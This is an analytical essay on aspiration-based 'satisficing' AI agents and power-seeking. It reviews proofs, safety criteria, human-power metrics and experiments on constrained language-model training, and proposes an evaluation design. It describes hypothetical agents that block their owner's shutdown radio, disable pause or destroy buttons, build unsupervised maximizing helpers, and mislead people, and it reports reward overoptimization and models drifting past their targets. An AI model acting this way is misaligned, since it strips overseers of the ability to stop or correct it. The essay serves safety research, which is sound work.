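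Turner and Tadepalli show that this covers maximizers, satisficers, the softmin rule, best-of-N sampling and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. It also covers any other rule that depends only on the expected values of the options, as long as B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. One such rule draws uniformly from all options whose expected Total lies between two limits. The same count should work for several metrics if we swap whole vectors between outcomes.

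It isn't enough for B to contain more options than A. Suppose a robot can switch itself off, which has a certain result, or stay on and choose between two gambles. One gamble yields apples with probability 0.7 and pears with probability 0.3, and the other reverses these probabilities. The values 10, 9 and 0 can be assigned to being off, apples and pears in six ways. A maximizer switches itself off in four of them: the two where being off is worth 10, and the two where it is worth 9, because the best gamble is then worth only 7. Uncertainty about what happens after staying on can therefore reverse the tendency.

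An agent's tendency to seek power also depends on the options it chooses between. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that picks a final screen at random from all those it could reach within 1,000 steps almost always has to leave the first room, because most of the screens lie beyond it. DQN, an early deep learning method, never learned to leave the room, so no change of reward could redirect it to the screens outside. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be easier to redirect and therefore to show stronger tendencies towards power. The planner of Dima and colleagues draws one action at a time, which may weaken this tendency, but it considers only actions that keep the target within reach, so it will acquire power if the target requires it.

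### Does a safety criterion break the symmetry?

Heitzig has replied that the argument seems to assume an agent that still chooses uniformly at random from some set of policies, whereas SatisfIA's agents choose by explicit safety criteria. The argument doesn't assume this, since the theorem also covers maximizers and the softmin rule. But the theorem does require the agent to treat outcomes alike apart from their values. A safety score that stays the same when outcomes swap values violates this condition, and Turner and Tadepalli say their results may not apply to rules that aren't retargetable.

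We can test this by replacing death with being switched off. The agent again accepts any outcome worth at least 3, but now takes the acceptable outcome with the lowest loss. If being off has a loss of 0 and each kind of fruit has a loss of 1, the agent switches itself off whenever that is acceptable, which is in four of the six orders. If we swap the losses, it stays on in all six. The criterion breaks the symmetry in favour of whichever outcome has the lower loss. A criterion that prefers short plans would tend to favour being off, while one that prefers low variance can favour blocking an interruption.

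Soft selection partly restores the tendency to seek power. Suppose 100 acceptable outcomes require the robot to stay on, each with a loss of 1, and switching off is also acceptable, with a loss of 0. With β = 1, the softmin rule switches the robot off only 2.6 per cent of the time. If the designer instead makes the best outcome ten times as likely as the worst, this rises to 9 per cent. The randomness that protects against errors in the safety score therefore also makes the agent more likely to seek power when more of the acceptable outcomes require it.

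### What the count says about a real agent

The theorem counts assignments of values but doesn't give the probability of each one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such counts therefore reveal little about any particular agent, because an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. For example, there are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her across, but this doesn't mean that a decent person is just lucky not to want to rob her.

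This objection has some force for aspiration sets. A robot that is switched off brings home no apples, and no user would choose a metric that credits it with any, so many of the rearrangements are irrelevant. The count matters more when designers know little about which goals a training process will produce. SatisfIA tries to avoid that situation by hand-coding the decision rule, although a learned world model could still misrepresent the metrics.

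Thorstad also describes a decision problem in which the designer replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there, so designers could neutralize most agents by offering it to them. If a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, which also weakens the original argument about being switched off.

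Even an agent that benefits from power need not pursue it by every available means. Thorstad points out that most people have a use for money but don't rob banks, because they also care about other things. An aspiration set can represent these other concerns as upper limits, and its ceiling reduces how much power the task requires. But the set contains only the limits that someone has thought of.

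### When people would rather stop the agent

One critic of the SatisfIA project objected that the real problem is conflicting goals, not maximization. An agent whose goal is to make a few trillion paperclips, and no more, has a bounded goal, but people who found out about it would still want to shut it down. The surest way for the agent to finish would be to take away their ability to interfere.

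A target can make this necessary for the orchard robot. Suppose it can pick at most 20 kilograms a day, and its owner calls it off by radio on three days in five. If the robot leaves the radio on, it can expect to pick at most 8 kilograms a day, but its target is 10. To reach the target, it has to switch the radio off on at least one day in six. Every acceptable plan therefore includes blocking the owner, so no safety criterion can prevent it.

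Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a severe problem, but traces them to conflicts between people, because the agent gets its tasks from someone with the authority to give them. He thinks the system should reject the paperclip task because it probably interferes with other people's goals. For the most powerful systems, a kind of human jury might have to approve each plan. He expects such a jury to reject nearly all maximization tasks and accept mostly aspirations, so he studies how to fulfil aspirations safely.

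This reply moves much of the burden from the planner to the review. The planner can still reveal some conflicts. If the user adds a metric for blocked calls and sets its upper limit to zero, the orchard task becomes infeasible, and the planner can report this instead of switching off the radio. But someone has to anticipate that the radio matters, and a jury may not foresee an objection that arises after it approves the plan.

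The user could also count a day on which the owner stops the robot as if it had picked ten kilograms. The robot then never needs to block the owner to meet the target. But it could meet the target by provoking the owner into stopping it every day, so the user would need another criterion to rule this out.

### Why not build a maximizer?

An agent can also acquire power indirectly by creating another agent. In a short forum post, Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer that can modify itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. If U is the quantity it cares about, then in general

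E[U, if a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists]

because the maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected value and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. (An exception is a world in which others punish maximizers.) If the satisficer has a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold, it may be simpler to create a maximizer and leave the strategy to it.

The inequality shows only that creating a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, not that the satisficer prefers it. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her expected result before the toss is 8.5.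 She would turn down the nine if she were a maximizer, which would raise her expected result to 9. To meet her target, she therefore has to rewrite herself as a maximizer before the show begins.

In Sally's place, SatisfIA's planner wouldn't need to rewrite itself. With a target of exactly nine, it would raise its aspiration to ten after winning the toss and turn down the offer of nine. But it would behave just like a maximizer, because nine is the highest expected result possible in the game.

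A ceiling weakens the argument considerably. An agent that accepts only an expected 8 to 11 paperclips would overshoot its target if it built a machine that made as many as possible. But the target applies to the average, so the agent could still meet it by building the machine with a small probability. If the machine would make a million paperclips, building it with probability 1 in 100,000 and otherwise doing nothing gives an expected Total of ten.

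The agent could also build a helper that maximizes the probability of ending up with 8 to 11 paperclips. Such a helper respects the ceiling but may go to extremes to make sure of the result. The helper could also keep working after the episode, when the metrics no longer count what it does. Another commenter on Armstrong's post considered this the actual problem, since building a helper that gathers resources without limit is often simple and effective, and the helper may continue unsupervised once the original agent has what it needs.

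Having several targets doesn't close the loophole. When a commenter suggested that maximizing one quantity could ruin another, Armstrong replied that the agent can combine them by taking the smaller of their surpluses over their thresholds. For an aspiration set shaped like a box, a helper could maximize the distance to the nearest side. The commenter answered that each additional target makes it harder, perhaps exponentially, to neglect whatever the list leaves out. This is plausible when the neglected things are closely connected to the listed ones, but nobody in the discussion proved it.

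### What do the safety criteria say about delegation?

Since a target set can permit delegation, the safety criteria have to discourage it. Most of them were not designed for this, and their definitions suggest the following effects:

| Criterion | Effect on delegation to a maximizer |
|---|---|
| Low variance | Favours a helper that reliably hits the target |
| Uniform random choice | Makes delegation as common as its share of the acceptable plans |
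| Low disordering potential | Favours a predictable helper that leaves the agent with little influence |
| Low divergence from a default policy | Discourages delegation only if people rarely delegate such tasks |
| Small terminal-state distance | Ignores what the helper does after the episode |
| Short plans | Favours delegation if starting the helper takes a single step |

Preferring low variance rules out the one-in-100,000 plan, which has a variance of about ten million, but it also gives the agent a reason to prefer the helper that maximizes the probability of success. Choosing plans at random offers little protection once the agent has picked one that includes a helper, because the helper need not choose at random. Attainable utility preservation should penalize a helper that obeys the agent, since such a helper changes what the agent could achieve, but it may not penalize one that takes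 no orders and doesn't affect the agent's options.

SatisfIA acknowledges this gap in a footnote to its introduction, which says that its ban on maximization would need an additional rule, something like "do not cause maximization by other agents", but that this is beyond the project's present scope. Such a rule would be hard to state. A robot that buys apples from a shop pays a business that may be trying to maximize its profit, and few people would want to forbid that. If the rule covers only newly created agents, the robot can hire an existing maximizer. The user could limit the number of programs the robot starts or the money it hands over, but the limits would depend on the task.

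### Scoring power directly

Another approach is to measure power directly. Heitzig considers measures of an agent's power, resources or control an important class of safety criteria. Counting all reachable states may take too long, so he has looked for approximations that a planner can compute step by step. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which he wrote with Ram Potham, instead measures the power of the people around the agent.

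The robot in this design doesn't try to guess what people want. For each person h and each goal g that the person might have, it estimates the probability V(h, g) that the person would achieve the goal, given their limited information, their mistakes and what others do. The person's power in bits is

W(h) = log₂ X(h), where X(h) = Σ_g V(h, g)²

Someone who can reliably choose any one of four goals has X = 4 and two bits of power. The robot's reward at each moment is

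U = −( Σₕ 1/X(h) )^1.1

and it favours actions that lead to a high discounted sum of these rewards over time. The fraction 1/X makes the robot averse to inequality, because extra options raise the reward more for people who have few. The exponent of 1.1 discourages the robot from sacrificing power at one time for power at another.

Heitzig and Potham chose this formula partly to protect a person's last choice. If two people have two options each, the sum of the fractions is ½ + ½ = 1. If one person loses an option, the sum exceeds 1 no matter how many options the other gains, so the robot has no reason to make this trade. But the protection depends on how many people benefit. With three people who have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If one loses an option and the other two end up with eight each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, and the reward rises. In a large population, small gains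 for many people could outweigh the loss of one person's last choice.

The metric also gives the robot reasons to be helpful. When it computes what people can achieve, the robot assumes that they expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. It can therefore raise their power by making commitments, such as labelling its buttons and promising to do what the labels say. It also avoids offering too many options, because people make more mistakes with long menus. If β measures how reliably a person picks the right option, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, or about six for β = 2. In one simple model, where people give a wrong command 10 per cent of the time, the robot asks for confirmation twice before it obeys.

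The only other evidence comes from the grid world with the locked door. The robot learned to open the door because it treated every open square as a possible goal, so giving the person access to new squares raised its reward. The experiment doesn't test what happens when people disagree with each other or want to stop the robot.

### A helpful robot that won't be switched off

The calculations for such conflicts are less reassuring. If the robot has one button that pauses it and another that destroys it, and can disable either, it will generally leave only the pause button working, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It leaves the destroy button working only if it thinks people are very unlikely to press it. If it considers itself very useful, it may disable the pause button too.

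A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a person can achieve two goals alone and six more with the robot's help, so X = 8 without a stop button. A working button adds the goal of stopping the robot, but the person also presses it by mistake with probability p when pursuing any other goal. With the button,

X = 2 + 6 · (1 − p)² + 1

This is greater than 8 only if p is below about 9 per cent. If the robot helps with 100 additional goals instead of six, p has to be below 0.5 per cent. The more useful the robot is, the fewer mistakes it tolerates before it takes the button away. A robot that overestimates its usefulness would therefore tolerate too few mistakes, just when people have most reason to stop it.

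Heitzig and Potham list several other side effects. The robot may gain more power than the people it helps, for example if its research produces findings that only it can understand. It may give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour if those beliefs lead them to cooperate better. It may also shift power from some people to others. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people expect of others and what others actually do, which would discourage some of this deception. To make people less dependent on the robot, its designers could have it assume there is a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against human power. They also call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach, such as world models that are convenient for the robot but wrong.

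This design has no separate task. Its main objective is a measure that might have served as a safety criterion, which the aspiration-based planner would use only to rank acceptable plans. The robot softly maximizes this function of the world, which SatisfIA's first hypothesis rules out. Because the measure determines everything the robot does, it can motivate useful work such as unlocking doors. A criterion that only ranks acceptable plans cannot do this if none of them includes that work. But no target set limits the damage if the measure is wrong.

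Limits on power would fit better into an aspiration set. The user could require that each person's power stay above a certain level, that the robot's power stay below another, and that the pause button work with probability at least 0.999. Separate lower limits would prevent the robot from trading one person's last choice for other people's gains, and the robot would have no reason to keep increasing human power once it had met the limits. But Heitzig and Potham's metric depends on what the robot will do later, so the planner can't add it up step by step like an ordinary evaluation metric. The designer would have to compute it under a fixed assumption about the robot's behaviour, and the limits would be only as reliable as that assumption.

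## What have tests of agents with several bounded targets shown?

The arguments for and against safety criteria rest mostly on proofs and small worked examples. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria but don't measure whether any makes an agent less harmful. Their main experiments count how many policies the planner tries before finding suitable reference policies. They also mention preliminary experiments with a single metric, which suggest that an agent could learn its reference policies by trial and error. Both sets of experiments concern whether the agent can reach its target, not what else it does on the way. SatisfIA's website lists simulations in AI safety gridworlds among the team's methods but doesn't report a comparison of the criteria.

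The nearest evidence comes from agents that share only part of the design, such as a ceiling, a threshold or a secondary score.

### Holding two scores at their targets

As with best-of-N sampling, training a language model against a reward model eventually makes its answers worse while their scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a second, fixed reward model in place of human judges because human ratings are expensive. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) called the score at which the decline begins the proxy point, and tested whether a model does better if it stops there.

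Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score measured how closely the model's line resembled the original, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. A separate evaluation score averaged three measures of similarity to the original text and three measures of variety and length. They chose this evaluation score because it rises and then falls as a model maximizes either of the first two scores. They did not intend it as a model of human preferences.

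They compared five training methods, all variants of a standard algorithm called PPO:

| Method | What the model does | Part of the design it tests |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximizes a weighted sum of both scores, with a limit on its distance from the original model | None (maximizer) |
| All-PPO | The same, with a ceiling on each score | Ceilings on a maximizer |
| PPO-SAT | Minimizes the squared distance of the scores from their targets | Target set |
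| μ-PPO | Stays as close as possible to the original model, with a floor under each score | Secondary criterion with floors |
| ξ-PPO | Stays as close as possible to the original model while both scores hit their targets | Secondary criterion with a target set |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the best evaluation scores over five training runs each, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO kept both scores below their ceilings but did less well, probably because its training was unstable. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, ξ-PPO's performance held up better than PPO's.

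Both successful methods adjust the weight of each score during training, raising it when the score is below its target. In ξ-PPO, a score above its target can get a negative weight, which pushes the score back down. The weights in μ-PPO cannot fall below zero, and its intent score kept rising past the proxy point, which may explain its slightly worse result. This is some evidence for giving a score an upper limit as well as a lower one.

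Of all these methods, ξ-PPO is the closest to an aspiration-based planner. It has an exact target for two expected scores and uses hard selection to minimize the divergence from a default policy. For a single choice, the solution has the form

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( ξ₁ · r₁(a) + ξ₂ · r₂(a) )

where π₀ is the original model, r₁ and r₂ are the scores, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are their weights. The model still chooses at random and gives every answer that the original model might write some probability. Hard selection by disruption or plan length usually leads to a corner instead, so the success of ξ-PPO doesn't show that hard selection is safe for those criteria.

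PPO-SAT's weaker result is hard to interpret as a test of a target set without a secondary criterion, because the method also limited the model's distance from the original and its published formula penalizes the score of each line instead of the average. The intent score of a line is either 0 or 1, and the target was 0.48. A matching intent therefore receives a penalty of (1 − 0.48)² = 0.27, while a wrong one receives 0.48² = 0.23. Taken literally, the formula slightly favours getting the intent wrong every time. Penalizing the squared difference between the average score and 0.48 would avoid this fault.

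Performance also depended on the values chosen for the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues set them at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for similarity, and ξ-PPO did worse when they moved both up or down by 10 per cent. With lower targets, the model improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. With higher targets, training gave too little weight to staying close to the original model and pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. Targets chosen using the correlation between the two scores worked better than targets found for each score separately.

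To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues first trained ten models to maximize one score or the other, and observed where the evaluation score began to fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, also trains unrestricted maximizers to find the proxy point. Overshooting that point does no harm when it produces badly written dialogue, but a designer can't safely find the proxy points for a climate-managing system this way. Another version, NM-PPO, adjusts its targets within a single training run, which saves computation but still requires access to the evaluation score.

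The experiment used the same evaluation score to help set the targets and later to judge the results. It shows that a well-placed target can prevent a known kind of decline, but it doesn't test whether staying close to the original model prevents harm that the designers did not measure.

### Thresholds for a maximizer

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of satisficing to language models without retraining them. Its method, SITAlign, steers the model while it writes. For each new token, SITAlign takes ten candidates and estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be after each one. It then looks for the probabilities that maximize expected helpfulness, minus a penalty for departing from the original model, while keeping expected harmlessness above a threshold. The solution has almost the same form as the one for ξ-PPO:

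π(z) ∝ π₀(z) · exp( [ Q₁(z) + λ · Q₂(z) ] / β₁ )

Q₁ and Q₂ are the estimated final scores for helpfulness and harmlessness after token z, and β₁ is the strength of the penalty. The weight λ is zero if the answer would meet the threshold anyway.

A preliminary test supported the use of a threshold for harmlessness scores. A language model wrote 20 answers to each prompt in a set, and a reward model rated their harmlessness from −36 to 0. Another language model, GPT-4, judged more than 90 per cent of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless.

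The main experiments compared SITAlign with MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted combination of the scores. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of a baseline model, and the measure was how often they were at least as good. SITAlign beat MOD by 22.3 per cent on helpfulness with a threshold on harmlessness, and by about 10 per cent on helpfulness with a threshold on humour. It also did better on summary quality with a threshold on faithfulness. MOD scored higher on the qualities that had a threshold. SITAlign therefore gained helpfulness partly by giving up harmlessness above the threshold, which is an improvement only if the threshold is high enough.

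These experiments maximize helpfulness subject to minimum thresholds on other criteria, so they do not test an agent that aims for a target set. Helpfulness has no upper limit, and only the penalty for departing from the original model restrains its maximization. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether such thresholds reduce overoptimization.

SITAlign controls single answers more tightly than an aspiration set would. It applies the same threshold at every token, so an answer that begins harmfully must still end up acceptable, provided the estimates are correct and a suitable continuation exists. Dima and colleagues' planner can aim below the original target in one state if it aims higher in another. A designer who cares about each episode could copy SITAlign's rule, but the task would more often be infeasible.

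Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) tested agents that combine thresholds with a disruption score in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. The agents learn one reward for the task and another for leaving the environment undisturbed. They never add the two together, but compare actions on one reward first and then on the other. In versions with a threshold, all values above it count as equal, so the agent turns to the second reward once the first is good enough. When the task reward comes first, such an agent is a satisficer with hard selection by a safety criterion.

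The reward for low disruption is potential-based. In the basic form of such a reward, the agent receives Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is a number that describes the state. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is Φ(final state) − Φ(initial state), so an agent that moves a chair and puts it back loses nothing. Because this type of criterion adds up step by step, a user could also include it in the aspiration set as a metric with its own limit. But like the terminal-state distance, it does not penalize temporary harm.

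Vamplew and colleagues compared their agents with an ordinary learning agent that had only the task reward. In each environment, they judged the agents by a performance function that described what the designer really wanted, but they did not train the agents on it. The agents with thresholds could find policies that balanced the task against disruption, but they sometimes stopped doing anything useful while learning.

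The experiments also showed that a small error in estimated values can lead an agent to choose a more damaging plan. Suppose an agent needs a task reward of at least 10. A careful plan is worth 10.1 and causes one unit of damage, and a careless plan is worth 12 and causes five. If the agent underestimates the careful plan's reward by 0.2, that plan appears to miss the threshold, and the agent switches to the careless one. The same error would hardly affect an agent that maximizes a weighted sum, unless the two plans were almost tied.

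An aspiration-based agent that learned its reference policies could have the same problem, because its list of candidates for each direction either includes an action or leaves it out. Soft selection makes choices within the list less sensitive to errors, but it can't select an action that the agent has wrongly excluded.

### Language models that drift away from their targets

A designer could tell a language model to keep several quantities within bounds. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with four text-based tasks that leave out maps and other spatial details. In one, the model has to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. Two others require homeostasis, one by keeping a single quantity within a healthy range and the other by keeping several there. The simulation occasionally disturbs these quantities, and the model has to correct them. The fourth task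 is to balance two goals that have no upper limit but bring diminishing returns.

When goals have diminishing returns, balancing effort between them gives a larger total benefit. For example, if the benefit of each of two goals is the square root of the effort spent on it, dividing 100 units of effort equally gives a total benefit of 14.1, while spending everything on one goal gives 10.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two models, each in ten trials of 100 steps per task. The models understood their goals and often behaved sensibly for many steps. Then they began to ignore their target ranges, increase a single quantity without limit, or repeat patterns from their earlier actions. Once this started, they usually didn't recover.

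Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models resembled runaway optimizers and had not merely lost track of the conversation. The repeated patterns also fit a simpler explanation. A model that tends to continue the pattern in its own record of actions could keep increasing a quantity without trying to maximize anything. A test could distinguish the two explanations by giving the models their instructions and the current state at each step, but no record of earlier actions. If the drift disappeared, pattern continuation would be the more likely cause. Newer models might behave differently.

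These tests are closer to target sets than tests with thresholds are, because the homeostasis tasks have both upper and lower bounds, but they include no separate safety criterion. They show that a bounded goal doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour if a learned model chooses the actions. This supports SatisfIA's preference for hand-written decision rules, though it isn't evidence that such rules would work in the same tasks with an imperfect world model.

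### How to compare the criteria

None of these experiments keeps the target set fixed while varying both the safety criterion and the strength of selection. A team could do this in simulated delivery worlds on a five-by-five grid. The agent would have ten steps and six actions: four moves, staying put and using whatever is in its square. Another character, who represents a person, would move around and could call the agent off. With six yes-or-no facts, such as whether a vase is intact or a parcel has arrived, each world would have at most

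10 · 25 · 25 · 2⁶ = 400,000 states

which is small enough for exact backward calculations. The computer should generate 200 worlds at random, because hand-built worlds like the side-effect gridworlds tend to expose one particular fault.

The agent's two metrics would be parcels delivered and battery charge used. In each world, the team would centre the aspiration set well inside the feasibility set and try it as a single point, as a box covering 10 per cent of each metric's feasible range, and as a box covering 30 per cent. All agents in a world would share an aspiration set, reference policies and a shrinking schedule.

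The criteria would be low variance, low disordering potential, low divergence from a default policy, small terminal-state distance, attainable utility preservation and short plans. A seventh would be a placebo that assigns a random loss to every action in every state. Without it, the team couldn't tell whether a criterion works because of what it measures or because any consistent ranking has the same effect.

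The team would test each criterion with one hard-selection agent and one soft-selection agent, and compare them all with a single agent that draws its candidates uniformly, making 15 agents for each size of the aspiration set. To make the criteria comparable, the team should choose β in each state so that soft selection uses half as many bits as hard selection. It should also record the final action probabilities, because mixing the candidates can undo part of the selection. A maximizer of a weighted sum of the metrics would show how much protection the aspiration set provides without any criterion.

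A second team would define the harm without knowing the criteria. Its definition should cover permanent damage, temporary obstruction, interference with the person's choices, and damage that appears up to fifty steps after the episode. The agents would never receive these measures of harm. The first team would adjust its settings only in other worlds with other kinds of harm, so that the same score isn't used both to set up the agents and to judge them.

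Some harm may be unavoidable, so the result needs a scale. If the harm adds up over the episode, a linear program can find H_min, the lowest expected harm of any policy that meets the aspiration. Let H_random be the expected harm under uniform selection and H the expected harm with the criterion. The share of avoidable harm that the criterion removes is

R = (H_random − H) / (H_random − H_min)

R is 1 if the criterion works as well as knowing the harm, 0 if it works no better than a random draw, and negative if it works worse than a random draw.

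To illustrate R, suppose the courier's expected number of deliveries must be exactly five, and disturbance is now the hidden harm. The maximum-entropy plan serves as the random draw.

| Selection | Expected disturbance | R |
|---|---|---|
| Least harmful acceptable plan | 3.5 | 1 |
| Random draw | 4.36 | 0 |
| Lowest variance of deliveries: careful first day, then careful or rushed | 3.5 | 1 |
| Lowest variance of deliveries: rushed first day, then resting or careful | 4.5 | −0.16 |
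| Fewest working days | 5 | −0.74 |

The two plans with the lowest variance both make four deliveries half the time and six otherwise, so the criterion can't distinguish between them. One is the best acceptable plan and the other is slightly worse than a random draw. The team should therefore report how it breaks ties. A strict preference for fewer working days leads to the most harmful acceptable plan.

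Rare disasters may barely change average harm, so the team should also report the worst 1 per cent of episodes. The team would need roughly 100,000 episodes per agent, or 500 in each world, to estimate a probability of 0.1 per cent to within about a tenth of its value. Testing 15 agents with three set sizes would then require 45 million action choices. At ten milliseconds each, these would take one processor a little over five days, plus the time for the farsighted criteria. Harm will differ more between worlds than between agents, so the team should compare agents within the same world and treat each world as one observation.

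If hard selection reduces harm more than soft selection, and the placebo doesn't reduce it, the criterion is measuring something related to harm. If hard selection lowers average harm but makes the worst episodes worse, the agent is probably exploiting something the criterion leaves out. If the placebo does as well as the real criteria while the maximizer does much worse, the protection comes from the aspiration set.
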